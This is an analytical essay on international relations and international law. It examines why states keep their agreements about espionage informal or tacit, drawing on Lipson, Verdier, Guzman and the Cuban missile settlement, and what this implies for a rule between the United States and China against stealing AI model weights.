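# Why states keep their understandings about espionage tacit or informal, and what this means for the theft of AI models

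## The forms a promise between states can take, and the legal position of spying

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its owner wants to keep confidential. Nearly every state practises it in peacetime, against friends as well as rivals, and states have almost never signed a treaty that limits it. They do follow some rules about it, most of which rest on habit or on private talks between governments. The best-known exception is a public pledge in 2015, in which the United States and China promised not to steal company secrets from each other over computer networks for commercial gain.

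An informal agreement is any understanding that states reach without a ratified treaty. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) argued that governments use such agreements to avoid a visible national pledge and the obstacles of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to be able to modify or drop the arrangement later, although the commitment is weaker. Whether this account fits spying, and what form would suit a rule against stealing AI models, depend partly on which forms are available and on what international law already forbids.

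### Espionage, company secrets and AI models

*Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan 2019) treats information as confidential when its owner can reasonably expect privacy, for instance because a government has classified a document or a firm keeps it behind a firewall. Reading newspapers and speeches is therefore not espionage. Political espionage is secret collection to serve a state's security and foreign policy. It usually targets other states' political strategies, economic ambitions and military capabilities. Commercial espionage is a state's theft of business secrets to benefit its own companies. Legal writers often call this economic espionage, and they reserve "industrial espionage" for one company stealing from another without government involvement.

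Political and commercial espionage differ in the purpose of the theft, so stealing the same file can count as either. Stealing a jet-engine design is political espionage if the state gives it to its air force, and commercial espionage if it goes to a domestic manufacturer of airliners.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Weight theft means copying them without the developer's permission, either by breaking into its network or through an insider. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It requires no break-in, because the outputs are the answers the other model gives its users, but it is disputed when it violates the owner's terms.

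### From treaty to tacit understanding

Suppose two governments want to follow the rule "we will not steal each other's company secrets". The most formal choice is a treaty, a written agreement that both intend to be legally binding and usually publish. A treaty normally binds a state only after domestic approval, called ratification; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must concur. An executive agreement is also binding, but the government concludes it on its own authority, without the legislative consent a treaty needs. A political commitment is an explicit promise that the parties do not intend to be legally binding, such as a passage in a joint statement.

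Less formal promises leave no public text. One leader can give another a private oral assurance, as American officials did in the Cuban missile crisis when they told Moscow that they expected to remove US missiles from Turkey. A government can later deny having made such a promise, and no official record will contradict it. A tacit understanding is the least formal kind, a shared expectation of restraint that rests on conduct and that the parties have never put into words.

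| Form | What the rule on company secrets would look like | In words? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A published article that forbids the theft, in force after ratification | Yes | Yes |
| Executive agreement | The same article over two ministers' signatures, with no Senate vote | Yes | Yes |
| Political commitment | A sentence in a joint statement after a summit | Yes | No, if both sides intend it so |
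| Private oral promise | An assurance in a closed meeting | Yes, but with no shared text | Disputed |
| Tacit understanding | Each side stops breaking into the other's firms, watches for the same in return, and keeps silent | No | Not by itself |

In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, George Downs and David Rocke (1987) describe how the last of these can come about when each state tries to influence the other's choices through its own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. In the example, one government might halt its break-ins for six months and see whether attacks on its own firms fall off. Lipson adds that each side must take a chance in the expectation that the other will take an equivalent one. If the two sides refrained from stealing only because neither had anything worth taking, they would appear to share a rule when they did not. An outsider who sees only the absence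 of theft cannot tell these cases apart, so claims that states observe unwritten rules of spying are hard to verify.

The United States has moved toward less formal agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) reports that executive agreements have been displacing treaties for decades and that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both. It also finds that many of the most consequential recent US agreements were nonbinding in whole or in significant part.

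### Binding and explicit

Whether a rule is legally binding and whether it is explicit are separate questions. A rule is explicit if the parties have put it into words. It is binding if breaking it breaches international law, which entitles the injured state to demand reparation and, within limits, to retaliate with steps that would otherwise be unlawful. When a state breaks a political commitment, which is not legally binding, the injured state can protest, cancel meetings or impose sanctions that were already lawful. A state that others see breaking either kind of promise loses credibility in later dealings.

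States can make an explicit promise first and make it legally binding later. Presidents Bush and Putin announced deep cuts in their strategic nuclear weapons, then in May 2002 signed a treaty that, according to the White House, codified those cuts in legally binding form. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) cites the episode in arguing that an agreement's legal form is separate from its content. A nonbinding pledge can require much more of states than a binding treaty does.

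An explicit rule can still be unclear. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a text on the basic principles of superpower relations. The political scientist Alexander George called it "a pseudoagreement" because it was very vague, and misleading about what Washington accepted.

A rule can also bind states even though nobody drafted it. Customary international law grows out of what states generally do, provided they believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Much of the legal argument about spying is over whether such a custom has formed.

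The usual test of whether a written agreement is legally binding is whether the parties intended it to be. Oscar Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, reported general agreement among international lawyers that this intention is necessary. His example was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a long and detailed accord on European security. Western delegations said during the conference that it involved no legal commitment, and there was no sign that the other signatories disagreed. A document's title does little to settle whether it is binding. The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs, in guidance that dates from 2008 at the latest, warns that calling a document a "Memorandum of Understanding" does not automatically make it nonbinding for the United States, and suggests an express disclaimer where there could be doubt. German government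 guidance, quoted by the University of Bonn in *Germany directs attention to questions surrounding non-legally binding international agreements* (2021), takes the same view of titles. Even a press communiqué can in principle contain a treaty. The International Court of Justice looks at the actual terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew up the text, according to a presentation on the Council of Europe's website.

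Lipson disputes the premise of this drafting advice. In a footnote he claims that international law ignores the gradations and regards virtually all commitments as binding, whether they are oral or written, and whether a head of state or a minor agency made them. His example is the SALT II arms treaty, which the US Senate never approved. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Lipson writes that international lawyers saw this wording as a clear commitment, while the Reagan administration argued for another year about what it meant.

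Anthony Aust, a British Foreign Office lawyer who wrote the main early legal study of informal instruments, held that states choose nonbinding texts deliberately and draft them accordingly. Raustiala agrees, and adds that an agreement is either legally binding or not, while its depth and monitoring can vary by degree. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman thinks that only the overall strength of a commitment matters. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, Raustiala (2008) replied that there is substantial evidence that governments pay close attention to whether an agreement is binding. His own notes cite some contrary evidence, Steven Ratner's suggestion that many officials neither know nor care about the distinction.

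Lipson's footnote looks legally wrong, or at least far too broad. Foreign ministries would hardly maintain rules for writing nonbinding texts if no such texts existed. Australia's DFAT, in *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, exempts them from the national treaty-making process because they create no legal rights or obligations by themselves. This does not undermine Lipson's broader account, which depends on visibility and reputation and hardly at all on what a court would hold. Bantekas (2023), in *Informal and Political Agreements as Sources of Obligation?*, takes a position in between, arguing that although states insist such texts do not bind them, their conduct gives the texts a political force of their own.

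### Peacetime spying in international law

Spying in wartime has written rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 define a spy as someone who, clandestinely or on false pretences, gathers information in a belligerent's zone of operations to pass it to the enemy. A soldier who scouts in his own uniform is not a spy. The captor may punish a spy caught in the act, but only after a trial. A spy who rejoins his own army and is captured later is a prisoner of war and is not liable for the earlier spying. The Regulations also permit the measures needed to obtain information about the enemy. The Lieber Institute's *International Law and Intelligence Gathering* (2024) quotes the American tribunal at Nuremberg: "By the law of war it is lawful to use spies". States could therefore agree on how to treat captured spies without giving up spying.

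There is no equivalent for peacetime spying. *The Riddle of the Sands* (Terry, 2020) finds no treaty and no firm customary rule that deals with it explicitly. When an American U-2 spy plane came down over the Soviet Union in 1960, the French delegate told the UN Security Council that no rules of international law existed on gathering intelligence in peacetime. The International Court of Justice could have ruled on the question in 1980, after Iran tried to justify the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran by alleging espionage there. The Court replied that Iran had not substantiated the charge and that diplomatic law had its own remedies for such abuses, and it did not decide the general question. Virtually every state makes spying against itself a crime.

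Lawyers disagree about whether spying is legal. Some infer that it is from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, under which states may do whatever no rule forbids. Others call it neither legal nor illegal. John Radsan, a former assistant general counsel of the CIA, advised colleagues to accept that espionage is beyond the law and move on. Germany's Constitutional Court called it "legally ambivalent" because international law does not prohibit spying but lets each state punish the spies it catches. At the other extreme, US Secretary of State Christian Herter told a Senate committee in 1960 that all espionage violates sovereignty.

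Navarrete and Buchan, like Terry, reject the general question of whether spying is legal and examine each act separately. The *Lotus* judgment, which defenders of spying cite, also holds that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory without permission. Under this rule, an agent who secretly enters a country to collect secrets breaks international law, as does a reconnaissance aircraft in its airspace. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about US flights over Nicaragua. In 2008, on similar grounds, a Canadian federal court refused the country's intelligence service a warrant for operations abroad. The rule does not cover satellites and listening posts outside the target's territory, because they do not enter it.

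Many scholars accept that intrusive spying would break these rules but argue that custom has created an exception, because nearly all states spy. Navarrete and Buchan answer that secret acts cannot build a public custom and that states have not claimed a legal right to commit them. Terry observes that accused governments deny the charge or keep silent. The Lieber Institute's post is more sympathetic to a customary right, since states' failure to react over time can count as acceptance. That is hard to reconcile with the protests, expulsions and prosecutions that regularly follow exposure, and the act-by-act view is more convincing where somebody physically crosses a border.

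The legal status of remote copying is much less certain. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, records agreement among its experts that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, and in some cases if it disables systems. Most of them thought that merely extracting data breaks no rule, however grave the loss. Britain's Attorney General went further in 2018 and denied that any specific rule of territorial sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Other lawyers hold that every unauthorised entry into a foreign computer is a violation, and several governments reacted to Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance as if they agreed. The legal case against an agent who plugs a USB drive into a computer in a foreign laboratory is therefore much stronger than the case against a colleague who copies the same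 files from their own country.

This matters for company secrets and model weights, which a thief can take from abroad. Most of the legal writing concerns political espionage, and Navarrete and Buchan confine their study to it. Lubin treats commercial espionage separately in *The Liberty to Spy* (2020). He argues that states have a limited liberty to spy for national security and international stability, though other states have no duty to tolerate it, and that spying to advance corporate interests abuses this liberty and is unlawful. His proposal would outlaw commercial espionage without a new agreement, but it depends on a right to spy, which he himself calls a controversial claim. Existing law offers little settled protection against remote theft, so a government that wants other states to leave its companies' files alone needs a promise in one of the forms above.

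## What a treaty adds to a promise, and what is lost without one

If a company breaks a contract, a court can decide what the contract meant and order compensation. The prospect of a lawsuit also influences the settlements that firms reach on their own. Governments have no equivalent. They can agree in advance to arbitrate their disputes, as members of the trade agreement GATT did, but a ruling mostly sets how far the injured side may retaliate. For this reason Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs.

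### Reputation in place of a court

Governments still sign treaties. Lipson argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a treaty makes a promise more believable because breaking it does more political damage. Senior officials make specific written promises in public, with the full authority of the state, and other governments remember them. A state that cheats loses credibility. It may also face retaliation and come to look like an enemy that makes promises in order to deceive. Lipson thinks formal pledges are the closest states can come to binding themselves.

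A state stakes less on an informal promise than on a treaty, because fewer people know of the promise or because senior officials are less directly involved. By the same reasoning, a secret treaty resembles an informal agreement. Lipson argues that governments often want to stake less, and accept a promise that is easier to abandon in return for less visibility, no ratification, more flexibility and greater speed. Even agreements on important subjects can be informal. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC, for example, set its production quotas informally although its members' economies depended on them.

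Lipson's examples give mixed support to the claim about reputation. Nineteenth-century governments that had defaulted on their debts tended to settle with their old creditors when they wanted to borrow again, which suggests that a bad reputation hurts a state most when it needs new partners of the same kind. Iraq and Iran agreed in 1975 that their frontiers would be "permanent and final". Saddam Hussein later declared the agreement void, even though, according to Lipson, this virtually ruled out useful agreements on Iraq's other border disputes.

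Some violations do little damage to a state's reputation. They may go unnoticed, or other governments may excuse them because the victim cheated first, circumstances had changed or the terms were vague. A state that already has a poor reputation also risks little by signing another treaty. Hitler and Stalin could still use their 1939 pact because each got his share of Eastern Europe at once and did not have to rely on the other's future conduct. A treaty can even help a dishonest government deceive its partner, because it raises the partner's expectations. Informal agreements raise expectations less, so they are less useful for deception.

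### When a promise holds

Lipson names three things that decide whether a state keeps its word: the immediate gain from breaking it, the future benefits that would be lost, and the expected damage to reputation. He does not write them as a formula. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state keeps its promise if

g ≤ q(V + R)

Here g is the gain from cheating, q is the chance that the cheating is discovered, V is the value of the cooperation that would then end, and R is the reputational stake. The left side is the state's certain gain from cheating, and the right side is its expected loss.

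Suppose two governments have promised not to steal secrets from each other's companies. Continued cooperation is worth 12 to each, in arbitrary units. A government that broke an informal promise would lose 4 in reputation, and one that broke a treaty would lose 10.

| Gain from cheating (g) | Chance of exposure (q) | Expected loss, informal promise | Expected loss, treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
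| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 11 | Only the treaty holds |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 6.6 | Neither holds |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 6.6 | Both hold |

A treaty prevents theft that an informal promise would not only when the gain from stealing is greater than the expected loss from breaking the promise but less than the expected loss from breaking the treaty. With a gain of 10, this happens when the chance of exposure is between about 45 and 62 percent. Below that range, a government can expect to gain by stealing under either form. When the gain is only 3, an informal promise is enough, and a treaty adds the work of negotiating and ratifying it without changing anyone's conduct.

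The superpowers' arms agreements fit this pattern fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union usually limited nuclear missiles by treaty, and surveillance made cheating on those limits hard to hide. They were more cautious about treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which Lipson attributes to the problem of monitoring, since production of these weapons was much harder to detect. This case corresponds to the row in the illustration where neither form holds.

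To damage a violator's reputation, exposure must also convince third parties. An injured government may be certain who broke the promise and still be unable to prove it to others. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, points out that third parties often cannot observe what happened, and that without a neutral judge the victim cannot credibly show who was at fault. The violator then risks less damage to its reputation, although the victim can still end its own cooperation. The formula leaves this out because it treats exposure as all or nothing.

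The benefits of cooperation alone, apart from any concern for reputation, can sustain an informal promise for years. In the last years of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, European central banks tacitly agreed not to convert their large dollar holdings into gold, and expected the United States to restrain its inflation in return. Lipson recounts that Germany and France abandoned their part when they concluded that the United States had abandoned its own, and the system collapsed.

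V is the present value of benefits that arrive over many years, so it depends on how much a government cares about the future. If cooperation brings 3 a year and next year's benefits count three quarters as much as this year's, V is 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. If a war is approaching and next year's benefits count only half as much, V falls to 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. A treaty's reputational stake shrinks in the same way, from 10 to 5. At a 50 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss from breaking the treaty drops from 11 to 5.5, so a gain of 10 is now enough to make breaking it worthwhile. Lipson calls this a paradox of treaties, because states use them to seal military alliances, yet they are weakest when war is near.

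### Verdier's dilemma

The political scientist Daniel Verdier (2015) argues in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution* that the usual explanations for the popularity of informal agreements, including Lipson's, list the drawbacks of treaties but don't explain how informal cooperation survives cheating. States accept the delays and rigidity of treaties to deter cheating, so an informal agreement that avoids these burdens seems to lose the protection too. Verdier calls this the dilemma of informal governance.

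His model uses three dimensions that Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed in 2000 for measuring how legalized an agreement is. Obligation means that the rules legally bind the parties. Precision means that the rules clearly define what each party must do. Delegation means that a third party, such as a tribunal, has authority to interpret and apply the rules. Informal agreements score low on all three.

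Verdier imagines two countries that repeatedly meet situations in which one has to give way. The country that yields loses b, and the other gains a larger amount, f. If neither yields, both get nothing. The best arrangement is to take turns, so the countries agree beforehand which one will yield in each situation. Which situation comes up is then a matter of chance.

Precision is the share of situations that the agreement clearly assigns to one side. When an unassigned situation comes up, both countries claim it and both get nothing. With f at 4 and b at 1, the two countries together gain 3 per round if every situation is assigned, and 1.5 if half are. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal agreement to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, left some situations unclear. Russia and the United States seemed to agree that Iran and North Korea should not get such weapons,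 but they had no clear common view about shipments to Pakistan or about boarding a foreign ship on the high seas.

Delegation reduces this damage somewhat, because a tribunal can settle the disputed situations later. But that takes time, and the winner gets less than it would have from an agreement that was clear from the start. Some governments also refuse to delegate. The United States, for example, stayed out of the International Criminal Court because it feared the court might prosecute American soldiers.

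The model represents obligation as punishment. If one country refuses to yield when its turn comes, both refuse to yield for one round and then resume cooperation. The country that refuses saves b now but loses the next round of cooperation, which is worth (f − b)/2 on average if each side gets its way half the time. With the values from Verdier's simulations, where f is 4 and the next round counts for 90 percent of the present one, a country does best to yield as long as b ≤ 0.9 × (4 − b)/2, which holds for b up to about 1.24. A treaty can therefore keep countries cooperating even when each would prefer to cheat, provided they don't lose too much by yielding.

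An informal agreement in Verdier's sense has no such punishment. A country that loses by yielding will therefore take the gains when it is its turn to benefit and refuse to yield when it is the other's turn. Scholars have often answered that informal agreements work among "like-minded" states. Verdier finds this answer incomplete. If "like-minded" means that a country benefits from yielding, it would yield without any agreement. If it means only that the countries' aims are close, each must know how close they are, and governments hide their aims. For example, Washington cannot be certain that Moscow prefers an Iran without nuclear weapons.

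A country could try to prove its good intentions by signalling, or doing something too burdensome to be worthwhile for a cheat. Making a treaty is such a signal, because it involves long negotiations and a fight over ratification. A government that plans to cheat, and expects to be punished for it, gains too little to justify that burden. Informal agreements are very easy to enter, so cheats join as readily as honest partners, and joining one is no evidence of a country's good intentions.

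In the model, an informal arrangement can hold if a country has an outside option, meaning another possible partner. Suppose a country known to be cooperative starts such an arrangement and can turn to someone else at any time. If its partner cheats, it leaves. A partner with no alternative then loses the relationship for good, which is much worse than one round of punishment. Even a partner with alternatives may behave, because it would be exchanging a country it knows to be reliable for one it knows nothing about. The threat of exit restrains countries that lose little by yielding, but those that would lose a lot exploit the arrangement and move on.

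Verdier compares this with couples who live together without marrying. The law offers them little protection, but the ability to leave gives both partners some. The analogy also shows a weakness in the argument, since being able to leave protects only people who could find someone else. The model also requires the country proposing the arrangement to have a reputation for cooperating already. If its willingness to cooperate is unknown too, its partner has no particular reason to stay.

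### When rivals have no other partner

Verdier tests the idea against two centuries of security agreements. He assumes that great powers have more alternative partners when they are less divided into rigid blocs. In the Concert of Europe after 1815, five great powers met as crises arose, without a founding charter or a secretariat. A power negotiating with one of the others had three more to turn to. By 1907 the same powers had formed two alliances with detailed treaties, and no alternative partners were left.

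By the mid-1950s, early in the Cold War, about 50 countries had signed formal, long-term defence agreements with the United States or the Soviet Union, and the superpowers later negotiated missile treaties with strong verification. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, governments turned more to informal arrangements, such as the Proliferation Security Initiative and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Verdier concludes that informal arrangements are more common when great powers are less polarized.

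These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. After the Cold War, the subjects of cooperation also changed from alliances and missile limits to export controls and terrorism, and these newer subjects may suit informal methods for other reasons. Verdier also mentions work by Songying Fang and Kristopher Ramsay suggesting that the cause runs the other way, with rigid alliances making it harder to look for other partners. He replies that countries signed rigid treaties in the first place because they had no alternatives. The superpowers' own conduct is a more serious difficulty for the theory. They were at their most polarized in 1962 and still ended the Cuban missile crisis through letters and an oral assurance.

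Washington can find other partners for a military coalition or an export control regime, but only Beijing can agree to stop its intelligence services from stealing American company secrets. Beijing likewise can get American restraint only from Washington. Verdier's remedy for cheating, which is to replace the partner, is therefore unavailable to them. His model leaves such rivals with either a treaty that they enforce themselves or an informal promise that they keep only because they give up little by keeping it.

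That is probably too pessimistic, because of how the model defines informality. Verdier argues that there is no legal basis for punishing a state that never legally bound itself, and he calls reputational costs undependable. But a state can impose lawful sanctions, cancel talks or resume break-ins without a treaty. In the inequality, V is the same for a treaty and an informal promise, and with V at 12 an informal promise holds at moderate gains even if its reputational stake is zero. Without another partner, there is one less way to deter a cheat, so retaliation and detection become much more important.

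### Why states weaken their own commitments

Lipson and Verdier both treat a weak commitment as something governments accept in exchange for convenience. Guzman compares international agreements with private contracts and finds this choice more puzzling. Business partners normally want their contract to be enforceable, because each can then rely on the other. Governments could get the same assurance by making the agreement a treaty, submitting disputes to a tribunal, or monitoring each other's conduct. Each of these makes cheating more damaging to the government that does it. Yet most agreements do not provide for a mandatory tribunal, and monitoring is often weak or absent.

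In Guzman's explanation, a broken agreement between states leaves the two of them worse off together. A company that breaks a contract usually pays the other company, so one side's loss is the other's gain. A state that breaks an agreement loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but its victim normally receives no compensation. Governments know this when they negotiate, and they know that they may one day be the side that breaks the promise. A stronger agreement prevents some breaches but makes the others more harmful to the two states together.

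Suppose the chance of exposure is 50 percent in the earlier example. If the gain from cheating is 10, a treaty prevents a theft that an informal promise would not. If the gain is 20, the state cheats under either form, and the treaty adds an expected reputational loss of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. Assume that each theft the treaty prevents would have caused the two states a combined loss of 6, after subtracting the thief's gain. If negotiators put the chance of a gain of 10 at 10 percent and the chance of a gain of 20 at 30 percent, the treaty prevents an average loss of 0.6 and adds one of 0.9, so the informal promise is better for the two states together. If the two chances are swapped, the treaty prevents an average loss of 1.8 and adds one of 0.3, so the treaty is better.

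Guzman also disagrees with Lipson that states choose informal texts for flexibility, because a government that wants flexibility for itself also wants its partner held to the bargain. He accepts that domestic politics, including the wish to avoid a legislature, partly explains the choice.

Guzman's argument is persuasive from the standpoint of states that expect to break their word sometimes, but less so when the interests of everyone affected are counted. A public breach warns other governments that a partner is unreliable, and a calculation limited to the two parties leaves out the value of that warning. The victim may also prefer a severe penalty if it discourages the next violation. Guzman does not claim that his explanation replaces all others.

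### Legal form, depth and monitoring

States can also weaken an agreement without changing its legal form. They can require only a small change in conduct or leave out any means of checking compliance. Guzman credits Kal Raustiala with observing that states can trade legal form against substance. A government can insist on modest duties when it must accept a treaty, and may accept ambitious duties only if they are not binding.

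In the inequality, the legal form changes R, monitoring changes q, and a deeper commitment usually raises g, because a ban on something valuable makes cheating more attractive. An informal promise with good monitoring can therefore be stronger than a treaty without it. If the gain from cheating is 10, a treaty with a 30 percent chance of exposure carries an expected loss of 6.6 and fails. An informal promise with a 70 percent chance of exposure carries an expected loss of 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 and holds. The treaty would hold if its ban were narrowed until the gain from cheating fell below 6.6.

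Agreements differ widely in how they monitor compliance. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, describes some institutions that carry out extensive and intrusive inspections and others that rely on the parties' own reports, which are often unreliable. Some let private groups make claims about what a state has done, while others reserve that right to governments or a central body. Agreements also differ in how they handle punishment. *What's left out and why?* examines agreements that lack formal enforcement provisions even where a statistical model predicts them, on the theory that states sometimes sign a formal treaty but leave punishment for breaking it to informal means.

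The trade-off makes records of compliance hard to interpret. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007, *International Law and International Relations*) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that every party obeys may have changed states' behavior less than a political commitment that some parties break. Comparing the two forms by how often states violate them would therefore favor the least demanding agreements.

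Interest groups can push governments toward agreements that look strong. Guzman quotes Raustiala's remark that many such groups "focus on bindingness", and expects those who lobby for an agreement to prefer a treaty. Companies worried about theft might get a treaty that defines the forbidden conduct narrowly and provides no way to investigate a complaint. By the numbers above, a nonbinding statement with a procedure that makes exposure likely would protect them better.

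## Publicity, secrecy and deniability

A treaty makes a promise more believable partly because everyone can read it. But a published rule about spying also gives outsiders information about a secret activity, so a government that wants restraint from a rival may prefer a promise that leaves no public record. The best-documented promise of this kind helped to end the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why a secret agreement is usually informal

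Before the First World War, European governments could sign a treaty and conceal its terms, or even its existence. The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky did much to discredit this practice by publishing secret wartime agreements from the Russian archives, and President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants" in his war aims. Lipson recounts in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that the French and British prime ministers, Clemenceau and Lloyd George, would not promise to give up secret agreements altogether. Wilson's adviser Edward House replied that they could still hold confidential talks, as long as the resulting treaties were made public.

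Modern treaties are public because legislatures usually debate and approve them openly, and because Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the Secretariat, which publishes them. Lipson argues that this is why secret agreements are now informal.

Neither requirement makes a secret treaty impossible. An unregistered agreement can still bind the parties, and *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* notes that states have sometimes flouted the publication rule. But a secret treaty lacks most of what makes a treaty worth negotiating. Because it is unregistered, the injured state could not invoke it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice, and third parties unaware of the promise would not think worse of the state that broke it.

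### The Cuban missile settlement

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worked out the public part of the settlement in messages to each other. On 27 October Kennedy proposed that Moscow remove the missiles under UN observation and send no more. In return, Washington would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would dismantle the missiles. In a broadcast message on the 27th, he had also asked that the United States remove its comparable missiles from Turkey and that both governments declare their pledges at the United Nations.

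President Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On the evening of 27 October he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey but could say nothing about it in public. NATO had formally decided to station the missiles there, and a unilateral announcement would have damaged the alliance. Withdrawal would take four to five months. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, participants in the crisis later explained that the United States could not appear to trade its allies' protection for its own. In a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the national security adviser McGeorge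 Bundy recalled that the promise would be void if the Soviets made any reference to it.

Khrushchev then tried to get the promise in writing. In a private letter of 28 October, he acknowledged the "delicacy" of the matter for President Kennedy, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Two days later, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. He said he would not exchange even the most confidential letters on the subject, because nobody could know when they might surface and they could do irreparable harm to his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back before hearing from Moscow because refusing it would only have weakened the oral assurance, as he explained in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador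 to the US Dobrynin* (1962).

Robert Kennedy's fear was reasonable, since Soviet officials released the letter three decades later. Written secrets had surfaced before. The protocol in which Hitler and Stalin divided Eastern Europe in 1939 survived on microfilm in captured German archives. Moscow called the films forgeries until 1989, but historians had a text to examine. Historians studying an oral promise have only the participants' recollections.

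Few Americans knew of the deal to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, though more knew than Robert Kennedy admitted to Dobrynin. He named only two officials besides the president, while Burr and Nuti count nine Americans in all in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Vice President Johnson was not one of them. The administration told Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that it was replacing obsolete weapons with missile submarines. Kennedy and Defense Secretary McNamara denied any deal to the Italian prime minister, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that removing the Jupiters had no connection to the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the Air Force removed the Jupiters in April 1963 without its leaders knowing where the orders had come from.

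Many people suspected a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported in January 1963 that almost everyone he had talked to in Rome believed there was one, and that some saw the April deadline for removing the missiles as a clue. Without a document or a confession to confirm these suspicions, Washington did not have to admit anything. The official story lasted until a 1989 conference in Moscow, where Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen confessed that he had removed an explicit reference to the deal from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

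The two governments also described the promise differently. Dobrynin's telegram called it an "understanding" and reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the word. Rusk maintained that he had wanted Moscow to receive the news about Turkey "only as information". Because the Jupiters were already due for removal, some have argued that they were never part of a bargain. Lipson finds it more convincing that Washington timed and disclosed the decision to remove them to win Soviet acceptance of the larger settlement. Dobrynin's telegrams support Lipson. They report Robert Kennedy defending the reliability of an oral promise, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had made none.

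Even the public half of the Cuban missile settlement remained informal. In December 1962 Khrushchev asked Kennedy to formalize the pledge not to invade Cuba in documents registered with the United Nations. Kennedy answered that he also needed assurance that Cuba would commit no aggression, and left the matter to negotiators in New York. A later American memorandum, published by the State Department, described the result as an implicit understanding "which was never formally buttoned down". It added that the Soviet missiles had gone and that the United States had not invaded.

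The private assurance was unusually easy to keep. The Jupiters were obsolete, so Washington gained little by keeping them, and their removal was a single act that Moscow could check within months. Khrushchev pointed out in December that he could demonstrate the withdrawal of his missiles, whereas Kennedy could not do the same for his long-term pledge not to invade. A promise to limit spying is closer to that pledge. It has no completion date, and it is even harder to check, because a successful theft of secrets stays hidden in a way that an invasion cannot.

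### What a government admits by signing

Governments normally refuse to confirm their own espionage, and a written limit on it makes that refusal difficult to maintain. Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty that allowed each to break into the other's military telephone networks but not its civilian ones. Each would be implying that it breaks into telephone networks, because the treaty would make little sense otherwise.

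Agreeing to a complete ban is much less of an admission, because a state can renounce a kind of spying that it claims never to have done. China made the 2015 pledge on company secrets while denying that it stole them, and it could in principle do the same for AI models, whose theft it also denies. The admission problem is therefore most severe for partial limits, which are also the ones intelligence services would find easiest to accept, because they could keep the operations they value most.

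Signing a treaty on telephone networks would also concede that international law governs at least one form of espionage, and other governments could then ask why it did not govern the rest. *Confronting and Adapting* (Deeks 2016) describes how states have historically treated international law as inapplicable to intelligence work, and how they prolong the ambiguity by not specifying whether particular rules apply.

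The negotiations themselves can give away secrets, since each side reveals what it fears by what it asks the other to stop, and what it values by the exceptions it demands. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials put the chance that the United States can tap a certain type of undersea cable at 30 percent. American negotiators then insist on exempting cables from the treaty. If a state with this ability would insist 80 percent of the time, and a state without it 10 percent of the time, the officials should revise their estimate to

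(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

China would have learned this even if the talks collapsed the next day. Drafters can reduce the damage with general wording, as in the 1972 missile treaties, which protected "national technical means of verification" without naming satellites. But vague terms leave more room for argument over what counts as a violation.

A published limit also changes what happens when a government catches a spy. Without a rule, it can protest, expel a few diplomats or do nothing. Once both sides have made a public promise, the discovery is evidence that the partner broke its word, and legislators and journalists will ask for a response. If the government does nothing, its partner learns that it can break the promise safely, but sanctions may damage trade or arms talks over an incident that once ended with expulsions.

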